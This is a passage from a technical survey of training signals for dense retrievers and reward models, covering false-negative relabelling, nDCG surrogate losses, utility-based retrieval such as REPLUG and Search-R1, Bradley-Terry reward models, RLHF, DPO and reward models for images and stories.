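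They then trained E5, an embedding model with 110 million parameters, on several versions of the data. The table gives average nDCG@10 on 16 test sets from the BEIR benchmark and on the seven of them that come from sources outside the training data.

| Treatment of false negatives | All 16 sets | Seven unseen sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Drop the whole example | 0.506 | 0.423 |
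| Drop only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Relabelling false negatives helped more than deletion, presumably because it gives the model new examples of relevant passages. Dropping whole examples also discards the query and its correct labels. For a seven-billion-parameter retriever, relabelling raised the average from 0.504 to 0.518, while dropping the false negatives lowered it to 0.502.

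The new labels also contain errors. For a query about which of two named publications was a food magazine, GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines. On 670 pairs of queries and negatives, GPT-4o agreed with human assessors at a kappa of 0.39, and GPT-4o-mini at 0.32. Human assessors agreed with each other at similar levels on the TREC 2019 passages, although the samples differ.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced GPT-4o with openly available Qwen3 models and made the task more specific. The language model first copies from each passage a snippet that helps answer the query, or indicates that there is none. It then ranks the snippets. *ARHN* relabels a negative as a positive if its snippet ranks above the positive's, removes it from the training data if its snippet ranks lower, and keeps it as a negative if it has no snippet. It removes the lower-ranked passages because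 a partial answer is a poor example of either relevance or irrelevance.

Relabelling with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised E5's average on the 16 test sets from 0.508 with the original labels to 0.521. The 95% threshold gave 0.511. Relabelling with the eight-billion-parameter version lowered the average to 0.501. The smaller model changed more labels, turning 3.1 of every ten negatives into positives and removing another 3.9, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 for the larger one. It also agreed less with human assessors, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.37.

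Choi and colleagues' baseline scores for E5 trained on untreated data equal those of Thakur and colleagues to three decimals on all 16 test sets. These baseline scores seem to come from the earlier paper, so differences in training could account for part of the gain over untreated data.

On all 16 sets, their E5 scores for relabelling alone also match the earlier paper's scores for dropping the false negatives that GPT-4o-mini found. This looks like a mix-up, so the effect of relabelling alone on E5 is uncertain. Results for another retriever, built on Mistral-7B, are better evidence. Its average score was 0.546 without changes, 0.547 with filtering, 0.551 with relabelling and 0.554 with both.

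Positive labels can be wrong too. Contriever, a retriever trained without human labels, treats two random extracts from the same document as a query and its relevant passage, even when they are about different things. In *Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training*, Lei, Ding and colleagues (2023) gave more weight to pairs that the model itself scored as similar. In a short training run, this weighting alone lowered average nDCG@10 from 31.6 to 9.5 (out of 100), partly because some documents stopped contributing to training entirely. When they took several pairs from each document and compared each pair only with others from the same document, the average rose to 33.5.

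### nDCG and its missing gradient

Even with perfect labels, the contrastive loss differs from the measures that researchers use to compare search systems. The most common is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain:

$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2^{g_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the relevance grade of the passage at rank $i$, and $Z$ is the value of the sum for the best possible order. If a query has only one relevant passage, with grade 1, and it appears at rank $r$ within the top $k$, the formula reduces to $1/\log_2(r+1)$. This gives 1.00 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.50 at rank 3.

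nDCG changes only when two passages swap places. Suppose the relevant passage scores 0.70 and two others score 0.80 and 0.75. Raising its score to 0.74 leaves nDCG at 0.50, but raising it just past 0.75 increases nDCG to 0.63. The slope is zero between swaps, so gradient descent needs a surrogate loss.

**LambdaRank**, which Chris Burges and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2006, modifies the ordinary pairwise loss. That loss pushes the scores of a relevant and an irrelevant passage apart, with a force that depends on the difference between the scores. LambdaRank multiplies this force by the change in nDCG from swapping the two passages. With one relevant passage, swapping ranks 1 and 2 has a weight of 0.37, and swapping ranks 9 and 10 has a weight of 0.012, so training concentrates on the top of the list.

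LambdaRank defines gradients without an explicit loss, and for years its justification was empirical. In 2009 Pinar Donmez and colleagues found that small random changes to trained models did not improve nDCG, which suggests that training had reached a local optimum. In 2018 Xuanhui Wang and colleagues at Google identified a loss that LambdaRank minimises and derived related losses that provably limit how far nDCG can fall short of its maximum.

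**Listwise losses** compare all the candidates for a query at once. The contrastive loss is one of them, and with a single positive it has a simple relation to nDCG. Dividing through by the positive's exponentiated score turns its share into 1 divided by

$$1+\sum_i e^{(s_i-s^+)/\tau}$$

Every negative that outranks the positive adds more than 1 to this sum, so the sum is at least the positive's rank $r$. Hence

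$$e^{-L} \le \frac{1}{r} \le \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} = \text{nDCG}$$

A loss of 0.51 thus guarantees an nDCG of at least 0.60. In 2019 Sebastian Bruch and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for queries with several relevant passages and yes-or-no labels. The guarantee covers only the passages in the sum, which leaves out millions of others. This is another reason to use hard negatives, which are the passages most likely to outrank the positive in a real search.

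**Smooth approximations** replace the rank itself. A passage's rank is 1 plus the number of passages that score higher, and each passage's contribution to that count is a step from 0 to 1. In 2010 Tao Qin and colleagues replaced the steps with smooth curves and proved that the error in nDCG shrinks as the curves get steeper. In the three-passage example, a curve of width 0.05 gives a rank of 1.40 for the labelled passage and an nDCG of 0.79, when both should be 1.00. A width of 0.005 gives 1.02 and 0.99, but then a passage whose score is 0.1 away contributes almost no gradient. The smoothed nDCG can be higher or lower than the true nDCG, so raising it does not guarantee an improvement in the true value.

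### Surrogate errors and label errors

Training on a surrogate loss can make ranking worse even when every label is right. For example, two queries might each have two candidates, with the relevant passages ranked first at shares of 0.60 and 0.55. If training changes those shares to 0.95 and 0.45, the total contrastive loss falls from 1.11 to 0.85, but the second query's relevant passage drops to rank 2 and average nDCG falls from 1.00 to 0.82. A surrogate closer to nDCG would make this less likely.

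It would do little about a missing label. In the three-passage example, LambdaRank's pairwise gradient on the unlabelled relevant passage is 3.0 at the same temperature, still thousands of times the gradient on the irrelevant one. Even optimising nDCG exactly would not help, because nDCG depends on the same labels:

| Order of the three passages | nDCG with one label | nDCG with both labels |
|---|---|---|
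| Labelled, unlabelled, irrelevant | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Labelled, irrelevant, unlabelled | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Unlabelled, labelled, irrelevant | 0.63 | 1.00 |

When only one passage is labelled relevant, training does not reward the retriever for ranking an unlabelled relevant passage above an irrelevant one, and it strongly penalises ranking that unlabelled passage first.

Missing labels also distort comparisons between retrievers. Xiong and colleagues found that in the TREC 2019 track, nobody had judged 6% of the top-ten passages from BM25, 15% of those from ANCE and 26% of those from another dual encoder trained on BM25 negatives. Since unjudged passages count as irrelevant, nDCG probably understates the quality of both dual encoders. ANCE still had a higher nDCG than BM25, 0.648 to 0.506.

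The same effect may hide part of the benefit of relabelling. In Thakur and colleagues' results, E5's nDCG@10 rose from 0.442 to 0.497 on Robust04 and from 0.783 to 0.809 on TREC-COVID, which both have many judged passages per query. It fell slightly on Natural Questions and FEVER, which usually have only one or two labels per query. A retriever that has learned to accept more of the relevant passages may score lower on such sets when it ranks an unlabelled one first. But both sets also supplied training data, so E5 may instead have learned the annotators' habits from the original labels. Both explanations are tentative, because the seven-billion-parameter retriever improved on both sets.

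## Judging passages by the answers they support

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question and retrieved passages, then writes the answer. The person who asked may never see the passages, so developers can score a passage by how much it improves the answer, without asking anyone whether it is relevant.

*Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an outline of research on utility-centred retrieval, credits William Cooper with separating relevance to a subject from usefulness to the searcher in 1971. Search engines could not observe usefulness directly, so they estimated it from clicks and time spent on a page. With a language model, developers can run the same question with and without a passage and compare the answers.

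### Defining utility

If $a$ is the correct answer to question $q$, the utility of passage $d$ is the gain in the probability that the model (the reader) gives to that answer:

$$u(d) = P(a \mid q, d) - P(a \mid q)$$

Suppose someone asks when a village museum moved to its present building, an old mill. The answer is 1987, but without any passages the reader gives 1987 a probability of only 0.20 and gives another year a higher probability.

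| Passage | Probability of 1987 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| "The museum moved from the town hall to the old mill." | 0.21 | +0.01 |
| "The museum opened its doors at the mill in 1987." | 0.90 | +0.70 |
| "The museum dates from 1952." | 0.05 | −0.15 |

An assessor who judged only the topic could accept all three passages. But the reader already had the information about the move to the mill, and the founding date misleads it.

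*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses accuracy instead of probability. A passage's utility is the reader's score with the passage minus its score without it, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The passage about 1987 has a utility of 1 and the other two have 0. This version misses the harm from the founding date, because the reader was already wrong without it.

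Utility also depends on which other passages the reader has. A passage that repeats another adds little, as it would for a human reader, but passages can also complement each other. If a question asks where a film's director was born, one passage may name the director and another may give their birthplace. Together they supply the answer, though each could be useless alone. *Beyond Relevance* notes that most methods still score passages independently because this makes labelling and training much easier.

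### Distilling the reader's attention

Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, took their training signal from attention scores, the numbers inside a reader that determine how much each input token contributes to the next step. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Train the reader to answer questions from an initial set of passages.
2. Score each passage by averaging the attention scores over its tokens and over the reader's layers.
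3. Convert these scores into shares that add up to 1, and train a dual encoder to give the passages the same shares, using KL divergence as the loss.
4. Retrieve new passages with the dual encoder and repeat.

The method needs questions with recorded answers, but no relevance labels. In a preliminary test, the reader answered 48.2% of questions correctly from 100 passages, 46.8% from only the ten with the highest attention scores, and 42.9% from the retriever's own top ten. On Natural Questions, the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 retrieved passages rose from 59.3% for keyword search to 80.4% after two rounds of training.

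*Unveiling the Magic* (2024) adapts the method to decoder-only models, the design of most current language models, but attention may be a poor guide in such models. Zhang, Bi and colleagues ranked passages by the attention of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the ranking with measured utility. It had an nDCG@5 of 38.2 out of 100, below the 52.3 of the original search results. This does not necessarily conflict with Izacard and Grave's finding, because they trained their reader for the task, while Zhang, Bi and colleagues used general chat models.

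### REPLUG

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, removed the need to look inside the reader. It stays unchanged and only has to report probabilities, so developers can use a commercial model that they cannot inspect. Each training step works as follows:

1. Retrieve the 20 passages most similar to the query and convert their similarity scores $s(d)$ into shares, $P_R(d) \propto e^{s(d)/\gamma}$.
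2. Give the reader each passage separately, record the probability of the correct output, and convert these probabilities into shares, $Q(d) \propto e^{P(a \mid q,d)/\beta}$.
3. Adjust the retriever to lower the KL divergence from $P_R$ to $Q$.

The temperatures $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1. Every 3,000 steps, the system embeds the whole collection again with the updated retriever.

Suppose the museum passages have similarities of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.79, in the order of the table. The retriever's shares are 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, while the reader's are 0.001, 0.999 and 0.0002. The loss is 4.26, and training raises the score of the passage about 1987, which the retriever had ranked last.

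Subtracting the reader's original probability of 0.20 from all three scores would leave their shares unchanged, so REPLUG in effect trains on utility. But the shares always add up to 1, so if three passages each lowered the probability to 0.05, each would still get a third, and the retriever would not learn that all of them were harmful.

REPLUG can use ordinary text as its ground truth. Shi and colleagues took 800,000 extracts of 256 tokens, used the first half of each as the query and treated the second half as the correct output. The score is presumably an average per token, because the probability of 128 exact tokens is close to zero whichever passage the reader is given, which would make all the shares nearly equal.

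Most of the improvement came from adding retrieval rather than from training the retriever. The language model Codex answered 40.6% of Natural Questions correctly without passages, 44.7% with an untrained version of REPLUG, and 45.5% after training the retriever.

Likelihood is also a noisy signal. Sandhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Dense Retrievers with LLM Utility via Distillation* that an answer can have many valid wordings and that the likelihood score is sensitive to the answer's length. They therefore trained a small model to predict only which of two passages has the higher utility, then trained a retriever to match its preferences.

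This raised the word overlap between the reader's answers and the recorded ones from 23.9 to 27.0 on questions about scientific papers, and from 38.6 to 45.6 on questions about news. ColBERTv2, an existing retriever trained without feedback from this reader, scored 26.7 and 47.3, but its searches took four to five times as long. The new retriever's clearest advantage over ColBERTv2 is therefore speed.

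### Learning to search from final answers

A language model can also learn to write its own search queries. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models this way with reinforcement learning:

1. The model reasons about the question and may write a search query between special markers.
2. The system runs the query through a fixed search engine and inserts the results into the text.
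3. The model continues from there, either searching again or giving a final answer.
4. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise. Training changes the probabilities only of tokens that the model wrote, not of the inserted passages.

The only ground truth is a short recorded answer. Across seven question sets, a seven-billion-parameter model scored on average 41% higher than RAG baselines, and a three-billion-parameter model scored 20% higher. *ReSearch* (2025) also trains models to search, without using examples of good reasoning. These methods improve the queries rather than the retriever, which is fixed in most such systems, according to *Beyond Relevance*.

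A single reward for the whole attempt gives little information about individual searches. If the model searches three times and only the second search finds the missing fact, all three get the same reward when the answer is correct. With GRPO, a question also gives no signal when all sampled attempts succeed or all fail, because every advantage is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent trained only on correctness that stopped improving after about 2,000 steps, while still scoring below a smaller Search-R1 model. The paper attributes this to both problems.

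One remedy is to judge each search by its utility. *OASES* (2026) has the model answer the question from what it has found so far, and rewards each search by how much the new information improves that answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from rewarding intermediate steps, although the results depended on the signal and on which steps received credit.

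In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of Search-R1's final-answer reward and three methods that assign credit to individual steps. The final-answer reward had the best average in three of five settings.

The method closest to utility, IGPO, rewards each search by how much it changes the log-probability of the correct answer. With Qwen3-8B it scored 49.1, close to the plain reward's 49.5, but with a weaker base model it scored 29.7 to the plain reward's 45.5. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's probabilities were too noisy to guide training.

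IGPO also encouraged unnecessary searching. In a test, Qwen3-8B trained with IGPO averaged three searches per question, and 40% of the documents it retrieved had already appeared. With the plain reward, it averaged two searches, and 4% of the documents were repeats. The longer searches probably explain much of the repetition, since 36% of the documents were repeats when an untrained model continued from the same points.

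### Useful to which model?

A passage can help one reader and not another, because readers differ in what they already know and how well they use evidence. Zhang, Bi and colleagues measured this for four language models. For each question, they tested the top 20 search results and the human-labelled passages, and kept those that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that three of the models answered correctly.

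| Passages given to the reader | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| Top 20 search results | 58.1 | 58.4 | 64.1 |
| Human-labelled | 70.5 | 67.3 | 73.6 |
| Useful to that reader | 80.3 | 78.6 | 82.2 |

Only about half of the human-labelled passages counted as useful to a given model. Some were not useful because the model could already answer correctly without them. Others contained the answer but did not help. The unhelpful passages tended to be less predictable to the models, which may mean they were harder to understand.

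The bottom row shows an upper limit that a search system could not achieve, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the passages. This selection method also explains part of the row's lead over human labels.

Passages useful to one model also helped other models less. When the researchers chose only from the search results, Qwen3-8B answered 74.6% of questions with passages useful to itself, 60.6% with those useful to Qwen3-14B and 55.0% with those useful to Llama. It answered 58.4% with the unfiltered search results.

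Much of this drop may come from the definition of a useful passage. If Llama can answer a question without passages, no passage can count as useful to it, so its list for that question is empty. Without passages, Llama answered 11.5 percentage points more questions correctly than Qwen3-8B, so it could answer at least that share of questions when Qwen3-8B could not. If Qwen3-8B received no passages for those questions, this could explain more than half of the 19.6-point gap. The gap would then come more from which questions each model can answer without passages than from how well each uses the same text.

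The differences nearly disappear when models select passages without knowing the answer. Qwen3-8B scored 58.6% with its own selection and between 57.4% and 58.0% with the other models' selections. Llama did slightly better with any of the Qwen models' selections than with its own. Current selection methods seem to identify passages that are useful to models in general, and they fall far short of the ceiling.

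REPLUG also suggests that a retriever trained on one reader's preferences can help other readers. Shi and colleagues used only GPT-3 Curie to score passages, yet the trained retriever improved predictions for all eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested and helped Codex answer questions. A retriever can apparently learn from one reader which passages are generally useful, although it may also learn some of that reader's peculiarities.

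### Right answers without evidence

A passage can have high utility without supporting the answer. Izacard and Grave give the example of the question "where was Ada Lovelace born?" and the sentence "Ada Lovelace died in 1852 in London". She was also born in London, so a rule that accepts any passage containing the answer would wrongly label this one relevant. A utility score can be wrong in the same way. If the reader already assigns some probability to London as her birthplace, seeing the city's name may raise that probability, and training would then reward the retriever for finding a passage about her death.

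Rewards for final answers have a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions depended on documents missing from the Wikipedia collection that their agents searched. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. On 866 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced the searches in the successful attempts even though those searches could not have found the supporting documents. The answers probably came mostly from memory, though other documents may have contained some of them.

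Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, about as much as the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst training methods with Qwen3-8B. When Zhao and colleagues instead removed the affected questions from training, the choice of collection made little difference.

Models that gave better answers also did not always write better queries. Zhao and colleagues asked trained and untrained models to write the next query from the same point in a search, then measured recall, the share of supporting documents each query found. Three of the four training methods made the queries worse. With Search-R1's reward, recall fell from 41.7% to 37.2%.

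Utility can also undervalue good evidence. If a reader already knows the answer, a passage that confirms it has no utility under the accuracy definition, but a person may need that passage to check the answer. Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this benefit.

### When the answer has no key

Utility measures a passage's relevance by whether it supports a correct answer, so the measure is only as good as the check on that answer. Zhang, Bi and colleagues studied only factual questions because other kinds are very difficult to evaluate. Even for factual questions, their check is crude because it accepts any response that contains a recorded answer. If the recorded answer were 1987, the response "It moved in 1985, not 1987" would pass.

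REPLUG uses the text that actually followed instead of an answer key. But when a story could continue in several good ways, a passage that supports a continuation other than the actual one gets a low score. Having only one reference is therefore a problem for the retriever as well as the writer.

*Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) evaluates retrieval for translation using several established translation metrics, including BLEU and COMET. On a set of idioms, a similarity-based retriever already found a correct and useful document about 95% of the time, as judged by a language model. Training the retriever on utility raised this to 97–98% but improved the translations only a little. The benefit was larger where similarity predicted usefulness less well.

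When the answer is a long explanation or report, someone must first decide how to score it, and any bias in that score carries over to the judgment of the passages. If the score favours longer answers, a passage that only makes the answer longer will appear useful, and a retriever trained on that score will learn to find such passages.

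## Reward models learned from human comparisons

When there is no answer key for a long answer, developers can ask people to judge a limited number of outputs and train a reward model to predict how they would judge the rest. Most developers ask people which of two outputs is better rather than how good each one is.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

One rater may give an output 7 out of 10 where another gives it 5, and a rater's standards can drift over an afternoon. Raters don't need a shared scale to compare two outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between clips lasting one or two seconds. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. People could also judge behaviour that they could not demonstrate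 or describe with a formula. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

Comparisons can also be easier for a network to learn from than scores. In a test without human raters, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on either each clip's true score or only which of two clips scored higher. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

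The disadvantage of comparisons is that they record which output someone prefers but not how strongly, as *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. Its method lets people mark the strength of their preference, which adds the missing information but partly brings back the problem of getting people to use a scale in the same way.

### The Bradley-Terry model

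To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person chooses $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The loss is the cross-entropy of the person's choice, which equals the contrastive loss from retrieval with one negative and a temperature of 1.

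| Score of chosen output minus score of rejected output | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | −0.73 |

Training widens the gap in every row, but it has the strongest effect on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A score gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

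The formula predicts that raters will almost never make mistakes when one output is much better. If the scores differ by 5, it predicts that they will choose the better output 99.3% of the time. But people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the predicted probability to 95% and keeps a single slip from greatly affecting the scores.

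### What the scores leave open

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, the model could add a different amount for each prompt without changing either. A score of 2 for a poem and 1 for a recipe therefore doesn't show that the poem is better. These offsets can be harmless in reinforcement learning that uses only differences within a prompt, as GRPO does by subtracting the group's average reward.

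The scores also don't show why people's choices were split. If people choose response $A$ over response $B$ 60% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model also predicts 60%, which requires a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ between the two scores. The split could arise because everyone is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards $A$, or because 60% of people strongly prefer $A$ and 40% strongly prefer $B$, as might happen with a long and a short answer about which necklace to buy. The gap is 0.41 either way, but always giving $A$ would disappoint hardly anyone in the first case and 40% of people in the second.

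With more than two responses, the formula can also fail to fit when people disagree strongly. If 60% of people always choose the longer answer and 40% the shorter, every pair among a long, a medium and a short answer splits 60/40. No set of single scores predicts that split for all three pairs. A gap of 0.41 between neighbours predicts it for neighbouring pairs, but the gaps add up to 0.81 between long and short, which predicts a 69/31 split. If each pair appears equally often, the best compromise is a gap of 0.27 between neighbours, which predicts 57% for neighbouring pairs and 63% for long against short.

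Asking the same people again would help to separate indifference from disagreement, because indifferent people change their answers more often than people with a firm preference. The standard loss does not use this information.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines a reward model with a policy that trains on its scores. Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep networks in 2017. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed it as a general research programme for alignment, partly because users often have only an implicit understanding of what they want. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, using steps that became standard for chatbots:

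1. Fine-tune a language model on human-written summaries, then sample summaries from it and from other sources. For each post, show people a pair of summaries and ask which is better.
2. Take a copy of the fine-tuned model, add a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. Train the policy, starting from the fine-tuned model, to raise the reward model's score minus a penalty. Collect new comparisons on its outputs and repeat if needed.

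For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence from the policy to the starting model. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy makes a summary 150 times as likely as the starting model did, the penalty for that summary is 0.5. The penalty preserves some variety and keeps the outputs similar to those in the comparisons, because the reward model's scores become unreliable as outputs differ more from those.

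People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Length accounts for some of the improvement. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for it, the preference for their larger, 6.7-billion-parameter policy fell by about five percentage points, to 65%.

The penalty has a less obvious effect on split votes. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the policy that maximises the full reward is

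$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives $A$ and $B$ equal probability and people split 60/40, for a gap of 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy chooses $A$ 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it chooses $A$ 98% of the time. A modest majority among raters thus becomes near-unanimity in the outputs, even if the reward model predicts the vote perfectly.

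### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the separate reward model by solving the last formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\ln[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, that term cancels, just as an added constant does. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for the policy itself:

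$$L = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training uses gradient descent to raise the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, without reinforcement learning or sampling from the policy. The paper reports results as good as or better than existing RLHF methods, but leaves open how well the policy generalises to unfamiliar outputs compared with one trained on an explicit reward model. The method assumes that a single score per response explains every choice, so it treats a 60/40 split in people's choices between two responses the same way whatever the cause.

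### Reward models for images

Reward models for images take a prompt and an image and return one number that reflects both how well the image fits the prompt and how attractive it looks. Most start from a network already trained to match images with captions.

Jiazheng Xu and colleagues introduced the reward model ImageReward in 2023. Annotators ranked between four and nine images for each prompt, and each ranking yielded many pairs of images to compare. The model uses BLIP, a network that processes the image and the prompt together, followed by a small network that outputs the score.

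Yuval Kirstain and colleagues built PickScore in the same year from choices made in a free web application, where users typed their own prompts and picked the better of two images or declared a tie. PickScore embeds the prompt and the image separately with CLIP and multiplies the similarity between the embeddings by a constant, so it resembles the dual encoders used in search.

The Human Preference Score (HPS) series, by Xiaoshi Wu and others, began in 2023 with choices users made in a chat channel for image generation. Version 2 also fine-tuned CLIP, but on new comparisons from annotators. Version 3, from 2025, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that can read images. It predicts a range for each score instead of a single value, to account for uncertainty when people disagree.

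| Model | Comparisons | Source of judgements | Underlying network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 137,000 | Trained annotators | BLIP |
| PickScore | More than 500,000 | Users of a web application | CLIP |
| HPS version 2 | About 798,000 | Annotators | CLIP |
| HPS version 3 | About 1.17 million | Annotators | Qwen2-VL |

In its developers' tests, PickScore predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators. A model trained on half a million choices can learn what users usually pick, whereas a single annotator is also influenced by personal preferences, so the higher score does not mean that PickScore has better taste than people.

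Unlike text generators, image generators can also train directly on a reward model's scores, because the gradient can pass back through the pixels, as it does with a GAN's discriminator. Xu and colleagues trained a diffusion model this way, without reinforcement learning.

### How accurately reward models predict choices

According to Lambert and Calandra, reward models for language often reach at most 60–75% accuracy on comparisons kept out of training. Human disagreement explains part of the shortfall. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons and with their labellers on 77%. Their larger reward model, which was not trained on news articles, agreed with labellers on them 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

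The same reward model reliably detected some errors of meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher in 97% of cases. It was less reliable when a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it. The model scored the shorter version higher only 63% of the time, while other people chose that version 76% of the time.

Creative writing is a harder test, because two stories can both be free of errors and differ greatly in quality. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench to test such cases. Twenty language models wrote responses to prompts in 51 categories, from poems to marketing emails, and a filter removed the roughly 15% with serious grammatical, factual or other objective faults. Trained annotators rated the remaining responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark contains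 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

| Type of scorer | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score | 52.7% | 46.8–62.6% |
| General language models as judges | 53.9% | 42.0–68.7% |
| Reward models that first write out reasons | 64.6% | 50.3–81.8% |

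The means and ranges cover separate results for English and Chinese. The 81.8% that Ying and colleagues emphasise comes from one model in English. The other two models that write out reasons scored between 50% and 63%. General language models with extended reasoning did not consistently outperform those without it, so training on preferences probably matters as well as writing out reasons. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

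Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with accuracies of 95% on RewardBench, which tests for unsafe responses, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. The two benchmarks contain different texts and tasks, so the 42-point difference does not directly measure the effect of removing those cues. WritingPreferenceBench also did not fully remove differences in length. Its better English responses average 1,450 words and its worse ones 840. This gap should have helped any model that favours long texts, which makes the near-chance results more striking, but it may also have inflated the highest scores.

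Some of the detailed results may be unreliable. Two unrelated score-only models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out either one raises the mean only to 53.5%, however. The paper also stresses swings between genres, such as 18.2% to 81.8% on Chinese poetry, but nearly all scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests it contains only 11 pairs. The overall averages are much better evidence that these reward models had learned little about literary quality.

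### Reward models for stories

Training a reward model on stories helps, but it can also teach the model to recognise who wrote them. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on 1,133 prompts with four stories each, so random guessing would find the best story 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o used as a judge, scored 66.3%, while several dedicated reward models scored below chance. A person wrote the best story for 509 of the prompts, and existing models did much worse on these because they tended to score machine-written stories higher.

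Xia and colleagues then built about 100,000 training pairs. Some compared human stories by readership, some compared a human story with a deliberately damaged version, and many relied on a language model's choice. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 53.5% to 75.0% after training on these pairs.

The result depends partly on the labels for the 509 prompts. Annotators only confirmed that the human story was the best and did not rank the machine-written ones, so a model could score well by recognising human prose. An early version trained with human stories as the better examples scored below 30%, which Xia and colleagues attribute to superficial differences in language. The final model may still rely partly on such differences, since it tended to select stories with more extreme variation in sentence length than the best stories had.

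Another test avoids this confusion because one language model wrote all the stories. Annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and each reward model selected one story per prompt. The trained models' choices ranked below those of competing reward models in fewer than 30% of comparisons. This result is better evidence that the training captured something about quality.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a reward model to explain its judgement before giving it:

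1. Professional screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs, without recording their reasons.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis of each pair and made its own choice, once in each order. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses where both choices matched the screenwriter's.
3. The reward model learned to imitate these analyses.
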